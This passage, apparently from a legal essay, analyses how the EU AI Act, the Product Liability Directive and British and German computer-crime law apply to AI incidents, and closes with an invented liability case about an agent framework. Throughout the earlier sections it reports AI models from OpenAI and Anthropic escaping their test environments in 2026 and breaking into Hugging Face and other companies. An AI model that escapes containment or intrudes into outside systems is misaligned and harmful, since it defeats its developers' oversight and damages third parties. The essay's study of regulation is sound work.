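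Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

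The comparison is persuasive as policy, but the Act's text gives it limited support. Article 2(8) depends on whether someone has released a model or put it into service, not on whether it has caused damage. The article, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The exception fits neither case well, because Anthropic had meant its tests to take place in a simulation and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs.

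The Commission has a better argument about models that a company also sells. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of the most advanced models must reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, likewise distinguishes whether the Act covers a purely internal model from what duties a company has, even before release, for a model the Act does cover. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were all involved in the incidents, and all three had outside customers. On this view, a company that fails to contain such a model during a test could breach its duty to manage the model's risks, even if the test itself is exempt.

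That argument doesn't cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models kept inside a company may still fall under the Act. Under Pistillo's proposed reading, a company puts a model into service when it starts using it internally, unless the use is solely scientific research, and testing before that point stays exempt. This would cover a model that writes a company's code, but giving a model a hacking exam looks much more like testing. The definition of putting into service also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", which may exclude models that an American company uses only in the United States.

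### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of the most advanced models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. On 9 October the office's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

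Euronews made the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic public on 14 October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came after it.

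On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said only that it was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. If it does, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The duties were already in force when the models broke into the companies in July, but the Commission could not yet issue fines, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably contest a fine for what they did before August.

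A failure to report might be easier to establish. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this disclosure, although future incidents may not be reportable. Soares writes that, by the Commission's account, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May. In that incident, its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public directory of software.

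The AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can respond by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead limit models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. This would address the assumption that failed, whereas a ban on selling a model doesn't change how the company tests it.

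### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Fines go to public authorities, so an injured person needs a separate claim. The new Product Liability Directive provides one without requiring proof that the maker was careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. For software sold before the cut-off date, courts have to apply a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

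A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use, the effects of other connected products and any relevant security requirements. Under the recitals, a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. Judge Bloom's ruling in the Tesla case reached much the same result. A maker can't use a contract or licence to escape liability to the injured person.

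The directive covers attackers more clearly than the American rules in the last section. A maker's liability to the victim stays the same if a third party helped cause the damage, and the recitals give the exploitation of a security flaw as an example. The court also presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, though the maker can try to rebut this. From December 2027, a missing secure default could therefore make a compensation claim much easier to win.

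Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used professionally. The directive leaves purely financial losses, such as money stolen from a bank account, to other laws. Hugging Face and the other companies that AI models broke into in 2026 could not have used the directive, even if it had applied in time. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel raised a further difficulty with Soares. A manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will, and Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say this, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

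The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software too, which gives the company a strong reason to check the code before using it.

### Hacking tools in British and German criminal law

Criminal courts have to consider what the maker of a dual-use tool had in mind. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone will use it for a computer crime. It is also an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in one, even if the supplier does not want the crime to happen. Either offence carries up to two years in prison.

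The word "likely" is hard to apply because if 10,000 people download a free attack tool, at least one of them will almost certainly misuse it. On a broad reading, the offence would therefore cover most security tools on the internet. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for example whether the supplier gave it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. Screening users is therefore legally useful even though criminals can get round it, and a stated purpose like the one that accompanied ARTEX would not be a complete defence for a supplier in Britain who had seen criminals using the tool. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the supplier actually believed, not what a careful person would have realised.

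Section 202c of the German Criminal Code also carries up to two years in prison, but liability depends on the program's purpose. It applies to people who prepare certain data crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals feared that it would cover their ordinary tools, and three people, including the manager of a security company, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected the complaints in 2009 because they were not at risk under the section. A program falls under it only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for these crimes and that intention is outwardly recognisable, so a program that is merely suitable for them is not covered.

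A supplier who strongly suspects misuse but doesn't want it therefore faces less legal risk in Germany than in Britain. The German rule protects security research better, but gives developers less reason to screen users. It would still cover the attackers described by Italy's cybersecurity agency, because they modified a general agent program to break into systems. The maker of the original program would have committed no offence.

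### A framework, a host and a customer

An invented case set in 2028, when all these rules apply, shows how they fit together. Three volunteers publish Kite, a free agent framework. By default, it accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it, and the volunteers instruct users in the manual to run it only on a private network. Lodge, a company with 20 employees, runs Kite on its servers and sells access through a website for €10 a month. Eva, a freelance translator, gives her agent access to her email, her family photos and her clients' documents. An intruder finds Kite's open interface, deletes the photos and documents, and uses her email to take €4,000 from her bank account.

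| What went wrong | The volunteers | Lodge |
|---|---|---|
| Kite had no login | No duty, because they make no money from it | No duty under the Cyber Resilience Act if it offers only a website |
| The intruder deleted the family photos | Not liable | Liable under the Product Liability Directive if the service was defective |
| The intruder deleted the clients' documents | Not liable | Not liable under the directive, because Eva used them for work |
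| The intruder took €4,000 | Not liable | Not liable under the directive, because the loss is purely financial |

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to Lodge, even though Lodge made Kite's assumption of a private network false. NIS 2 doesn't apply either, because Lodge is too small. If Lodge also sold a phone app that needed the hosted agent, it would be a manufacturer and would have to provide a secure default for both the app and the agent. A breach of that duty would also help Eva, because a court could then presume that the product was defective. Lodge has only a website, so without that presumption she has to convince the court that customers were entitled to expect a login, which should not be hard.

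The AI Act adds little, because sorting email and photos isn't high-risk. If Lodge advertised the service for ranking job applicants, Article 25 would make Lodge a provider with the full set of duties. The volunteers would not have to help Lodge if they had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If one of Lodge's business customers decided on its own to use the service that way, the customer would take on the duties instead.

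The intruder has committed a crime in both countries, though Eva may never learn who it was. The volunteers and Lodge have committed no crime, since neither supplied a program intending or expecting someone to use it for a computer crime. If Kite were an attack framework and the volunteers had kept offering it to everyone after reading about break-ins that used it, British prosecutors might have a case. German prosecutors would need evidence that the volunteers had built it for crime.

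For the money and the documents, Eva would have to rely on her contract with Lodge, data protection law or national negligence rules. Each may help her, but the outcome would depend on the contract's terms and the country. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Her position would be worse if she had installed Kite herself on a rented server, as many people do with Ollama. There would be no integrator, and under all four sets of rules only the intruder would have done anything wrong. If the volunteers began to sell support at a profit, however, they could count as manufacturers. In that case they would have to give Kite a secure default and could be liable for the photos, even though the program would be no more dangerous than before.
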